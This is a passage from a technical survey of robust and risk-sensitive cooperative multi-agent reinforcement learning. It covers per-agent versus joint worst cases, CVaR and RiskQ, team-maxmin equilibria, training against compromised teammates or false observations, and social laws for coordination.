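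Contamination could not be used for this test. If the fail state is the worst state for every agent and worth zero to each, the per-agent targets add up to $r+\gamma(1-\rho)\sum_iQ_i$, which is also the joint target. In that case, training would have been the same under either definition for the algorithms behind all the StarCraft results and half of the robust results for buildings.

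## The same problem with risk measures

A team that knows its model exactly can still get bad results by chance. When the robots carry the beam north, half of their trips end in a jam even under the nominal model, and an owner who can't tolerate many jams may care more about the bad trips than about the average. Risk-sensitive methods therefore score a joint action by the lower tail of its returns, where a return is the total discounted reward of one run. The most common tail score is a worst case over probabilities, so a team that uses it must again choose between one adversary for the whole team and one for each agent.

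### Two scores for the lower tail

Let $Z$ be a random return and $F(z)$ the probability that it is at most $z$. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) defines value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z: F(z)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

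VaR is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, and CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. When $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean.

Suppose a delivery pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. At level 0.2, VaR is 10, because a failure has a probability of only 0.1. CVaR is 5, because failures make up half of the worst fifth of runs. If a failure cost the team 1,000 instead, VaR would still be 10, but CVaR would fall to −495. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that, in banking, VaR was the leading measure of market risk from the early 1990s despite criticism that it ignores the tail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, which is CVaR applied to losses.

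### CVaR as a worst case

We can also write CVaR as a minimum over reweightings of the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb E[\xi Z]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb E[\xi]=1.$$

The factor $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome and is capped at $1/\alpha$. To lower the average as far as possible, an adversary starts with the worst outcomes and multiplies their probabilities by $1/\alpha$ until the new probabilities add up to 1. These outcomes make up exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original distribution. For the delivery at level 0.2, the cap is 5, so the probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the average falls to 5.

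The reweighted distributions form an uncertainty set around the nominal one. CVaR is closely related to the total-variation backup, which equals $(1-\rho)$ times CVaR at level $1-\rho$ when the worst state is worth 0. For the beam at the north gate with $\rho=0.25$, CVaR at level 0.75 is 6.67, and three quarters of this is 5, the worst-case average found earlier.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning it satisfies four standard axioms. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) states that every coherent measure is a worst case over some set of reweightings. If each agent applies such a measure to its own return, the worst-case reweighting can differ between agents.

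The two winds, each of which shuts one robot's gate, show this if they are equally likely. At level 0.5, an adversary may double the probability of either wind. Each robot's adversary makes the wind that shuts that robot's gate certain, so each robot has a CVaR of 0. The team's CVaR is 1 because the team earns 1 under either wind. At level 0.75, each robot's CVaR rises to one third, and the sum of the robots' CVaRs reaches the team's only at level 1.

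As with uncertain models, the sum of the agents' CVaRs never exceeds the CVaR of their total. Maximizing the sum instead of the team's CVaR can again mean that both robots go indoors for a guaranteed 0.4 each, which lowers the team's CVaR from 1 to 0.8.

### Returns that rise and fall together

The agents' separate values sum to the joint value if their returns are comonotonic, meaning that they are all non-decreasing functions of a single random variable. For example, if each robot's return depends only on how calm the day is and is never lower on a calmer day, then the stormiest days are the worst for each robot and for the team, so the same reweighting gives the worst case for all of them.

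For CVaR at a single level, a weaker condition than comonotonicity is enough. Suppose four kinds of day are equally likely, and A and B earn (0, 1), (1, 0), (5, 5) and (5, 5) on them. These returns aren't comonotonic, because A earns more on the second kind of day than on the first, while B earns less.

| Score | A | B | Sum | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, level 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, level 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
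| VaR, level 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| VaR, level 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At level 1/2, the CVaRs add up because the first two days are the worst half for both robots. At level 1/4, they don't, because A's worst day is the first and B's is the second. *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (Huang, 2025) covers CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles that give the most weight to the worst outcomes. It proves that the agents' values add up if and only if a single random variable, whose values are the measure's weights, is comonotonic with every agent's loss. For CVaR, this means that all the agents share a worst event of probability $\alpha$. If they share such an event at every level, their returns are comonotonic.

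Adding up the agents' VaRs can overstate the team's VaR, whereas adding up their CVaRs never overstates the team's CVaR. At level 1/2, each robot's VaR is 1, so they add up to 2, but the team's VaR is only 1.

Actuaries can divide a total risk without using separate adversaries. *A tale of two allocations* (Mohammed and Furman, 2026) describes the Euler allocation, which for CVaR assigns each component its average loss in the worst tail of the total. These shares add up to the total's CVaR because they all come from the same outcomes. This resembles taking every agent's value from the team's worst model, and it also needs a rule for ties. In the four-day example at level 1/4, the first two days are equally bad for the team, so A's share could be 0 or 1. The definition Mohammed and Furman use splits tied outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, which gives each robot 0.5.

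However, the team's worst tail depends on the whole joint action. If B changes its action, A's share can change even though A's action stays the same. The allocation therefore divides the risk of a joint action the team has already chosen, but A can't use its share as a score for choosing an action on its own.

### Risk-sensitive IGM and two negative theorems

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, state what such scores would have to achieve. Let $Z_{\text{tot}}$ be the team's return and let each agent have a learned return distribution $Z_i$, which, like a learned individual value, need not describe real earnings. For a risk measure $\psi_\alpha$, the risk-sensitive IGM principle, or RIGM, requires

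$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a}\psi_\alpha\big[Z_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\big]=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}\psi_\alpha\big[Z_1(h_1,a_1)\big],\dots,\arg\max_{a_N}\psi_\alpha\big[Z_N(h_N,a_N)\big]\Big).$$

It is the counterpart of DrIGM, but uses a tail score instead of a worst case over models. With CVaR at level 1, it compares only means.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that taking a factorisation that satisfies IGM and replacing its individual values with return distributions does not guarantee RIGM. The counterexample for VDN has two agents with the same two actions. Action a yields 0.25 or 1 and action b yields 0 or 100, each with probability one half. At level 1/2, VaR is 0.25 for a and 0 for b, so both agents choose a. The team's return is the sum of theirs:

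| Joint action | VaR, independent returns | CVaR, independent returns | VaR, identical luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a) | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| (a,b) or (b,a) | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| (b,b) | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The first column of values comes from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its numbers. By VaR, (b,b) is by far the best joint action, because two independent gambles both fail only a quarter of the time. CVaR at the same level gives the same reversal. Shen and colleagues write that the two agents' returns are equal, but the values they report require the returns to be independent. If the two gambles always succeeded or failed together, (a,a) would be best and the example would no longer be a counterexample.

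Their counterexample for QMIX has a different cause. The team's return is the sum of the agents' cubed returns, which is monotone in each agent's return. Action a yields 2 for certain, and action b yields 3 or 0 with equal probability. The means are 2 and 1.5, so the agents choose a. But the means of the cubes are 8 and 13.5, so the team does better if both choose b. This failure occurs even with the ordinary mean, regardless of any dependence between the agents, because the mean of the cubes is not the cube of the mean.

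Theorem 2 extends the negative result to methods that learn whole return distributions but guarantee agreement only on the means. One of these, DFAC, models the mean and the shape of the joint distribution separately. In the counterexample, a single agent chooses between a certain 5 and an even gamble on 6 or 0. At level 1, VaR is the highest possible return, so the gamble has the higher VaR under the agent's own distribution. DFAC may transform the means 5 and 3 by any increasing function, here $5^x$, which gives 3,125 and 125. The gamble's shape adds at most 3 to the 125, so the certain payoff has the higher VaR under the joint distribution. For ResZ, another such method, Shen and colleagues reuse the VDN example with all returns doubled.

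They also discuss two methods designed for risk, RMIX and DRIMA. RMIX gives each agent a CVaR and combines these values with a monotone network, which is close to the per-agent definition. According to Shen and colleagues, RMIX satisfies RIGM only for CVaR at level 1. DRIMA combines the agents' quantiles monotonically, and another example with cubes shows that it can fail even for the mean.

### Adding the agents' quantiles

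RiskQ avoids these failures by building the joint distribution one quantile at a time. If $\theta_i(h_i,a_i,\omega)$ is the $\omega$-quantile of agent $i$'s return distribution, the joint quantile is

$$\theta_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a,\omega)=\sum_i k_i\,\theta_i(h_i,a_i,\omega),\qquad k_i\ge0.$$

VaR is a single quantile and CVaR is an average of quantiles, so for either measure, the team's value is the weighted sum of the agents' values. The agents' separate choices therefore maximise the sum, as in VDN. The proof assumes the weights are the same for every joint action. However, RiskQ's mixing network also receives the agents' quantiles, which depend on their actions. If the network uses these quantiles to set the weights, the proof no longer applies.

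Quantiles add up in this way when returns are comonotonic, meaning that they always rise and fall together. RiskQ therefore treats the agents' returns as comonotonic. Under that assumption, the per-agent and joint definitions of CVaR agree, so the method does not need to reconcile them.

If the robots in the two winds used their actual earnings as return distributions, RiskQ would predict that working outdoors together earns a total of 0 or 2 with equal probability, when the true total is always 1. It would give this choice a CVaR of 0 at level 1/2 and send both robots indoors. Training could correct the prediction by giving each robot a constant share of one half for working outdoors. But then RiskQ would also predict a fixed total when one robot works outdoors and the other indoors, when the true total is either 0.4 or 1.4.

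No choice of shares fits all four joint actions. At any level up to one half, the true quantiles are 1 if both robots work outdoors, 0.8 if both work indoors and 0.4 if they separate. The quantiles for the two matching choices add up to 1.8 and those for the two mixed choices to 0.8, but a weighted sum would make these totals equal. RiskQ therefore cannot represent the benefit of hedging, where one agent's good luck makes up for another's bad luck. It also cannot represent the beam when every outcome is certain, because each quantile then equals the return, and RiskQ requires the joint return to be additive.

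Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent every joint distribution, and they test more flexible versions. One combines the quantiles with QMIX's monotone network, which preserves RIGM for VaR. Another adds a correction that is zero at the agents' greedy joint action and never positive elsewhere, much like QTRAN's constraints. These versions performed worse than the original on two StarCraft maps, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the limitation doesn't matter much in practice. But the flexible versions may have been harder to train, and the maps weren't designed to reward hedging.

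### The 2023 experiments and later work

The experiments tested RiskQ on two small games and on StarCraft, with at least five training runs per result. In cliff navigation, two agents cross a grid to a shared goal, losing 1 point at each step and 100 if either falls off a cliff. RiskQ reached the best possible performance on both grids and did better than RMIX and DRIMA. In a game where one car follows another, it had higher returns and fewer crashes than its competitors. It kept this advantage in a version of the game where it used CVaR at level 1, so risk aversion can't fully explain the advantage.

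For StarCraft, Shen and colleagues used the Wang measure, which averages all the quantiles but gives the low ones more weight. On the map 3s_vs_5z, RiskQ reached its best win rate after 1.2 million training steps, and neither RMIX nor DRIMA matched that rate. A version of RiskQ that acted on the mean did less well, which is better evidence that caution helped than the comparison with RMIX and DRIMA. In another test, performance usually fell when about half of the agents used a different risk measure from the rest, though not on the simplest map. This test doesn't compare the joint and per-agent definitions, which coincide in RiskQ's model.

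Training is also harder because the cap on reweighting applies to whole runs. At level 1/2, an adversary that doubles the probability of a bad first step can't also double that of a bad second step. Suppose two rounds each pay 0 or 1 with equal probability. The CVaR of the total is 0.5, but an adversary that could double probabilities in both rounds would reduce the expected total to 0. The robust Bellman equation for rectangular sets allows this, so it doesn't compute the CVaR of a total return. RiskQ instead updates whole return distributions, but Shen and colleagues note that this update is not a contraction, so repeating it may not converge. They tried a modified update with better theoretical support, but it performed poorly.

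*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the coordination principle outside games, using it to coordinate several small power networks. Each agent has its own return distribution, and the method builds the factorisation into MAPPO, an algorithm that trains the agents' policies directly. Other work connects risk with how agents treat one another. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links optimism to a preference for risk, and *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies risk-sensitive cooperation when conditions change during learning.

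## When the adversary is a player, a compromised teammate or a false observation

So far, the adversary has mostly been a mathematical device that chooses a model or reweights chance outcomes. But some teams face a real opponent, and others include a member that has broken down, is under an attacker's control or receives false information. The designer of such a team has to specify whose value the adversary lowers and what it controls.

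### What a team can secure against one opponent

Suppose the two robots must again carry their beam through one gate, and a saboteur blocks either the north or the south gate. All three choose at the same time. The team scores 1 if the robots choose the same gate and the saboteur blocks the other one, and 0 otherwise.

Every fixed joint action has a worst-case value of 0, because the saboteur may block the gate the robots picked. The robust joint values are therefore tied, and the robots can guarantee more than 0 only by choosing at random.

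If robot A treats B as hostile too, even randomising does not help. B and the saboteur can both choose north. If A also goes north, the gate is blocked, and if A goes south, the beam has no second carrier. A can therefore guarantee only 0.

Now suppose both robots are loyal, and each randomises privately. Let A go north with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. The team wins with probability $pq$ if the saboteur blocks the south gate and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it blocks the north gate. The product of these two numbers is

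$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\;\le\;\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16},$$

so they cannot both exceed 1/4. The robots secure exactly 1/4 by each going north half the time.

If the robots can see a coin toss that the saboteur cannot, they can both go north on heads and south on tails. They then win half the time whichever gate the saboteur blocks. No scheme can guarantee more, because the probabilities of both going north and both going south add up to at most 1, and the saboteur can block the gate that they more often choose together.

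Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the solution concept for a team whose members cannot randomise together. Each member $i$ has a strategy $\pi_i$ and draws its action from it independently, the opponent plays $b$, and the team's payoff is $u$. The team solves

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N}\ \min_{b}\ \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf a,b)\big].$$

The adversary minimises the team's value and controls only the opponent, so this is a joint worst case. In the beam game the solution is worth 1/4. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) studies how much a team can lose when its members cannot correlate their choices. If $N$ robots must all choose the same gate, a shared coin secures 1/2, but by the argument above private randomising gives only $(1/2)^N$, which is 1/32 for five robots.

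Without a shared coin, the order of commitment also matters. If the saboteur had to announce its probabilities before the robots chose, its best option would be to block each gate half the time, and the robots would win half their games by agreeing on a gate. If the robots must commit first, they can guarantee winning only 1/4 of their games. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) use an equivalent game with pennies to show that the minimax theorem, under which the order would not matter, fails for team-maxmin equilibria. With the shared coin, the value is 1/2 in either order.

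As in robust Markov games, a Nash equilibrium can be poor for the team. In one equilibrium, all three players always choose north and the team gets 0. A team-maxmin equilibrium is the best equilibrium for the team, but computing one is very hard, according to the lecture notes. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that finding even an arbitrary exact equilibrium is CLS-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in a class for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Iimura (2024) shows in *On the team-maxmin equilibria* that team-maxmin equilibria also exist in some games with infinitely many strategies.

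### Training against every teammate at once

M3DDPG, a learning algorithm that Shihui Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains each agent as if all the others were trying to lower its value. In outline, agent $i$ solves

$$\max_{a_i}\ \min_{\mathbf a_{-i}\in\mathcal B_i}\ Q_i(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}),$$

where $\mathcal B_i$ contains actions close to those that the other agents would currently take. The adversary minimises agent $i$'s own value and controls everyone except agent $i$. If $\mathcal B_i$ included every action, a robot in the beam game would be in the position of the one that trusts nobody, and would value both gates at 0.

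This is a per-agent worst case even when the agents share a reward, because their uncertainty sets differ. A's adversary controls B, and B's adversary controls A. If the agents also shared an uncertainty set, they would have the same worst case.

Suppose each robot can lift a heavy beam or tidy the yard, and a broken or hostile robot idles. Lifting together earns the team 10, lifting alone earns nothing, and each robot that tidies adds 3:

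| | B lifts | B tidies | B idles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| A tidies | 3 | 6 | 3 |

If A expects the worst from B, lifting guarantees 0 and tidying guarantees 3, so A tidies. B reasons in the same way, and the team earns 6 when it could have earned 10. (The figures for these robots, here and below, are hand calculations.)

The restriction to nearby actions limits this pessimism. Suppose B plans to lift and A allows only for a probability $\varepsilon$ that B idles. Lifting is then worth $10(1-\varepsilon)$ to the team and tidying is worth 3, so A keeps lifting if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.7. A small $\varepsilon$ preserves cooperation but leaves A unprepared for a partner that has stopped working altogether.

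M3DDPG trains each agent to assume that all the others might make worst-case moves, but its designers tested it with only one agent that constantly did so. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, that a compromised unit in StarCraft could lure its M3DDPG-trained teammates out of the battle by walking away. Two followed, leaving the third to face three enemies alone.

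### One hostile member whose identity is unknown

Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may fail in any way at all, including the most harmful one. Li, Guo and colleagues give every agent a hidden type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if the agent is loyal and 1 if an attacker controls it. Nature draws the types before an episode begins, and at most one agent is hostile. Let $V_\theta$ be the team's value under types $\theta$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the attacker's policy. The loyal agents solve

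$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $p(\theta\mid H)$ is the probability of each type given the history $H$. The attacker minimises the team's value and controls one member. In effect the agents take a joint worst case for each possible culprit, then average over culprits.

In the beam game, this gives values between the security levels for a loyal and a hostile partner. If B is hostile with probability 0.1, the team secures 0.225 by randomising privately and 0.45 by using a shared coin, because it gets nothing when B is hostile.

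Li, Guo and colleagues compare their objective with one that uses the prior $p(\theta)$ at every history, which they regard as the implicit aim of earlier methods. Suppose the robots lift and tidy for ten rounds, with a 10 percent chance that one of them is broken and always idles. If the other robot never updates its belief, it keeps lifting, and the expected total is 90. If it starts tidying after the first failure, the expected total is 92.7. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, updating does at least as well as relying on the prior. The advantage is only over agents that return to the prior at every step, because a plan made before play can also include a rule such as "tidy after a failure". The proof also relies on beliefs converging to the truth. If a hostile agent behaves normally until one decisive moment, its teammates have no evidence to learn from until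 the damage is done.

The loyal agents may also come to suspect one another. Suppose that even two working robots drop the beam one time in ten, and each sees only whether the lift succeeded. Each robot is broken with probability 0.05, and they are never both broken. A knows that it works, so it thinks B is broken with probability 0.36 after one failed lift and 0.85 after two. By A's estimate, lifting is then worth only 1.4 to the team in expectation, while tidying is worth 3. B draws the same conclusion about A, so two working robots stop lifting. They recover once each sees the other tidying, which a broken robot would not do. But an attacker could tidy as a disguise, so robots that fear an attacker may go on distrusting each other. Each agent's objective uses its own belief, so differences between beliefs can bring back the incompatible choices that a joint worst case was supposed to prevent.

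Exact updating requires knowing how the other agents behave, so the algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, trains a neural network to estimate the types from each agent's history. Li, Guo and colleagues tested it on a toy matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. They trained five teams in each environment, then held each team fixed and trained a worst-case attacker against each of its agents in turn. The teams came close to the highest reward available under attack and did about as well as teams that knew the types. Their average reward across several kinds of disturbance, including random actions and noisy observations, was higher than the baselines' by 5.8 percent in the matrix game, 5.9 percent in foraging and 25.5 percent in StarCraft.

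### Adversaries with unknown aims

A faulty robot rarely does the most harmful thing possible, and an attacker may want something other than the team's failure. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, therefore let the hidden type include the compromised agent's goal. They judge a team policy $\pi$ by its Bayesian regret,

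$$\mathbb E_{(v,\rho)}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi',\rho}-V^{\pi,\rho}\Big],$$

where $v$ is the compromised agent, $\rho$ is its policy and $V^{\pi,\rho}$ is the team's value. Regret is the amount the team loses by not knowing in advance whom it faces and how that agent will behave.

There are too many possible goals to train against them all, so Kazari and Dán sort attacks by severity. They first train an ordinary team and record its value without an attack, $V_{\max}$, and its value under the most harmful attack through agent $v$, $V_{\min}^v$. An attack that lowers this team's value to $V$ has severity

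$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}^v}.$$

BATPAL divides attack severity, which ranges from 0 to 1, into $K$ equal bands. It trains a team against the worst attack in each band, weighted by the team's belief about which agent is compromised and how severe the attack is. The adversary controls one member and minimises the team's value, but it must stay within its band. Because severity depends on how the attack would affect the original team, while the adversary is trying to harm the current one, BATPAL runs the attacker against both.

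Less severe attacks have a smaller regret bound. Suppose $V_{\max}=20$, $V_{\min}^v=4$ and $K=4$. An attack in the lowest band leaves the original team with at least 16. A team trained for the worst case in that band guarantees at least as much, and no team can get more than 20, so its regret is at most 4. The general bound for band $k$ is $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min}^v)/K$, which is 16 for the highest band. The bound applies to a team trained for one known agent and band, but BATPAL deploys a single team that has to infer both.

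Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four bands in four environments. The following scores, calculated from their results, are averages over three attacks that no method was trained against. They are win rates for the two StarCraft maps, 2s3z and MMM, and rescaled rewards for the other two environments.

| Training method | Foraging | Spread | 2s3z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
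| EIR-MAPPO | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Gen-Maxmin (attacker with partial control) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| RAP (population of attackers) | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| MAPPO (no robust training) | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Trained against the actual attack | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

BATPAL had the highest average among the methods that were not given the attack in advance. Ordinary MAPPO beat two of the robust methods on Spread, so training against a badly chosen adversary can be worse than not training against one. EIR-MAPPO scored only 0.59 in foraging without an attack, compared with 0.97 for MAPPO and 1.00 for BATPAL. This contrasts with the earlier finding, on a different foraging map, that EIR-MAPPO cooperates as well as its baselines.

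Kazari and Dán conclude that BATPAL achieves almost no regret against various unseen attacks. The results on the MMM map fit that conclusion, but against one of the attacks on 2s3z, the BATPAL team won 52 percent of its battles, while a team trained for that attack won 83 percent. Removing beliefs lowered the win rate against another unseen attack on 2s3z from 72 to 33 percent. Training with the true type instead of an estimate gave only 34 percent, perhaps because the type label identifies a severity band but not the attack itself.

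### Caution without an adversary in training

If any subset of $N$ agents may be hostile, there are $2^N$ cases, or 1,024 for ten robots. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, want to prepare for all of them without training on any. Let $\phi$ be the set of hostile agents and $\pi_\alpha$ their policy. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ V^\pi(s)+\mathbb E_\phi\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha}V^{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)\Big],$$

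the team's ordinary value plus its average worst-case value. The adversary minimises the team's value and controls the agents in $\phi$. Their method, MIR3, replaces this with

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\big(r_t-\lambda\,I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)\big)\Big],$$

which involves no adversary. The mutual information $I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)$ measures how much the agents' histories reveal about their actions. It is zero if they ignore what they have seen. The reasoning is that a compromised agent misleads its teammates through what they observe, so agents that react less to their observations are harder to mislead.

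The same penalty discourages useful reactions. In the beam game, randomising privately gives zero mutual information, while following a shared coin gives $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Ignoring the coin therefore scores better than following it once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.36, and the secured value falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Li, Xu and colleagues use a much smaller $\lambda$ of 0.0005. In their StarCraft tests, values up to this level improved robustness and slightly improved cooperation, but both collapsed at larger values.

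They prove that the new objective is a lower bound on the original one, but this gives little assurance that the team will perform well under attack. The proof assumes that every history is equally likely, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. It also leaves out constants and drops the attacked team's reward from the bound, which is valid only if that reward cannot be negative. Because the bound omits this reward, it would be the same even if the team earned nothing under attack.

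The case for MIR3 is therefore mainly experimental. On six StarCraft tasks with one worst-case attacker, it was more robust than methods that train against adversaries, whether built on QMIX or on MADDPG, which M3DDPG extends. Methods that model threats explicitly took between 21 and 149 percent longer to train than MIR3. Li, Xu and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to ten small robots that had to gather in an arena two metres square while one of them acted as an attacker. Over ten runs, MIR3's average reward was 14.29 percent higher than the best alternative's. These tests don't show that avoiding enumeration was necessary, though, since a team of ten has only ten possible single attackers and 45 possible pairs.

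### False observations

An attacker may corrupt what the agents see rather than the agents themselves. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Songyang Han and colleagues, 2022) models this as a state-adversarial game, in which the true state is $s$ but agent $i$ sees $\rho_i(s)$, which the adversary chooses from a permitted set. The agent uses its policy to choose an action for the state it sees, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

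Han and colleagues show that a team may have no single policy with the highest worst-case value from every state, and that a robust Nash equilibrium may not exist either. A one-step version of a toy game from their paper illustrates the difficulty. In state 1 the team earns 1 if its two agents choose the same action, and in state 2 it earns 1 if they choose different ones. The adversary can show either state to either agent.

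If the adversary always shows both agents state 1, they behave identically in both states. When they match with probability $m$, they earn $m$ in state 1 and $1-m$ in state 2, so no policy's guarantees for the two states can sum to more than 1. Always matching guarantees 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and always differing does the reverse, so the best policy for one starting state is the worst for the other.

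The substitute objective averages over starting states before taking the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\rho\ \mathbb E_{s_0\sim\mu}\big[V^{\pi,\rho}(s_0)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. The adversary minimises the team's value and controls only what the agents see. Han and colleagues prove that a solution exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the toy game starts in state 1 with probability 0.7, the team should always match, which guarantees 0.7. The price is that the guarantee holds only on average over starts, and this team earns nothing whenever the game starts in state 2.

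An attacker who corrupts one agent's observations can only make it take actions that its policy would choose for some permitted observation. An attacker who controls the agent, and knows as much, could choose any of those actions and others as well. A team that can withstand the takeover of any one member can therefore also withstand false observations given to one member. The results of Li, Guo and colleagues are consistent with this. Their agents tolerated observation attacks they had never encountered, while a baseline trained for false observations did not tolerate unfamiliar actions. A guarantee against one compromised member no longer applies if the attacker deceives every agent at once, as in the toy game.

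### Guarantees for agents with their own goals

Agents can share an environment without being a team. Delivery vehicles from different firms use the same roads but have separate rewards, and each firm wants to know how much the others could reduce its own. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives such agents a per-agent guarantee. A social law is a restriction on what agents may do, such as a one-way rule, and the guarantee concerns how well each agent does if they all obey the law and otherwise plan as though they were alone.

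Let $E_i$ be the best expected reward that agent $i$ could earn if all the others followed a default, such as standing still. Each agent plans for this imagined situation, and often several actions are equally good. Fernandez and colleagues allow the adversary to choose among these equally good actions for every agent, including agent $i$, so as to minimise agent $i$'s reward. If $\Pi^*$ is the set of joint policies that use only such actions, the lowest result is

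$$F_i=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^*}V_i^\pi.$$

For positive rewards, the largest share of its solo value that every agent is sure to receive is

$$\alpha^*=\min_i\frac{F_i}{E_i}.$$

The adversary cannot make a vehicle ram another if ramming would be a poor solo plan, so it is much weaker than M3DDPG's unrestricted adversary would be. The calculation is also manageable because it requires solving only two decision problems per agent, one to find the solo plan and one to find the worst case.

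Two robots start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and need to swap places. Each earns 1 on arrival, and both get nothing if they collide. Each has two equally short routes, and they collide if both go through the same corner. The adversary can choose routes that make them collide, so $F_i=0$ for both. If a law allows only clockwise movement, each robot has one route, they never meet, and $\alpha^*=1$.

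As with the two winds, the agents' worst cases may not be able to happen together, so their individual guarantees can add up to less than the group is certain to earn. This difference does not matter to firms that keep their earnings separate.

A law that increases $\alpha^*$ may still be bad, because it can also lower what agents could earn alone. Fernandez and colleagues simulated pairs of agents on grids two cells wide, where fast moves sometimes slipped and slow ones never did. These tests used costs, so the ratio that defines the share has to be inverted. A law requiring slow movement reduced the guaranteed cost for agents passing in opposite lanes when fast moves succeeded 60 or 80 percent of the time. For agents swapping corners under the clockwise law, the slow-movement law helped on short grids but hurt on long ones. Without the clockwise law, requiring slow movement only increased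 the cost of swapping corners.

Laws also require someone to impose them before the agents meet. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, consider two robots that need different charging bays but have no agreed rule and no way to communicate. A hostile partner could always take the same bay. Even a willing partner may choose the same bay by mistake if both have to choose at once, and two identical robots that follow the same fixed rule are certain to clash. Their strategy keeps both possible arrangements open and commits to one as the other robot's movements reveal its intention. In three case studies, it coordinated with every randomly encountered agent that was willing to accept one of the workable arrangements.
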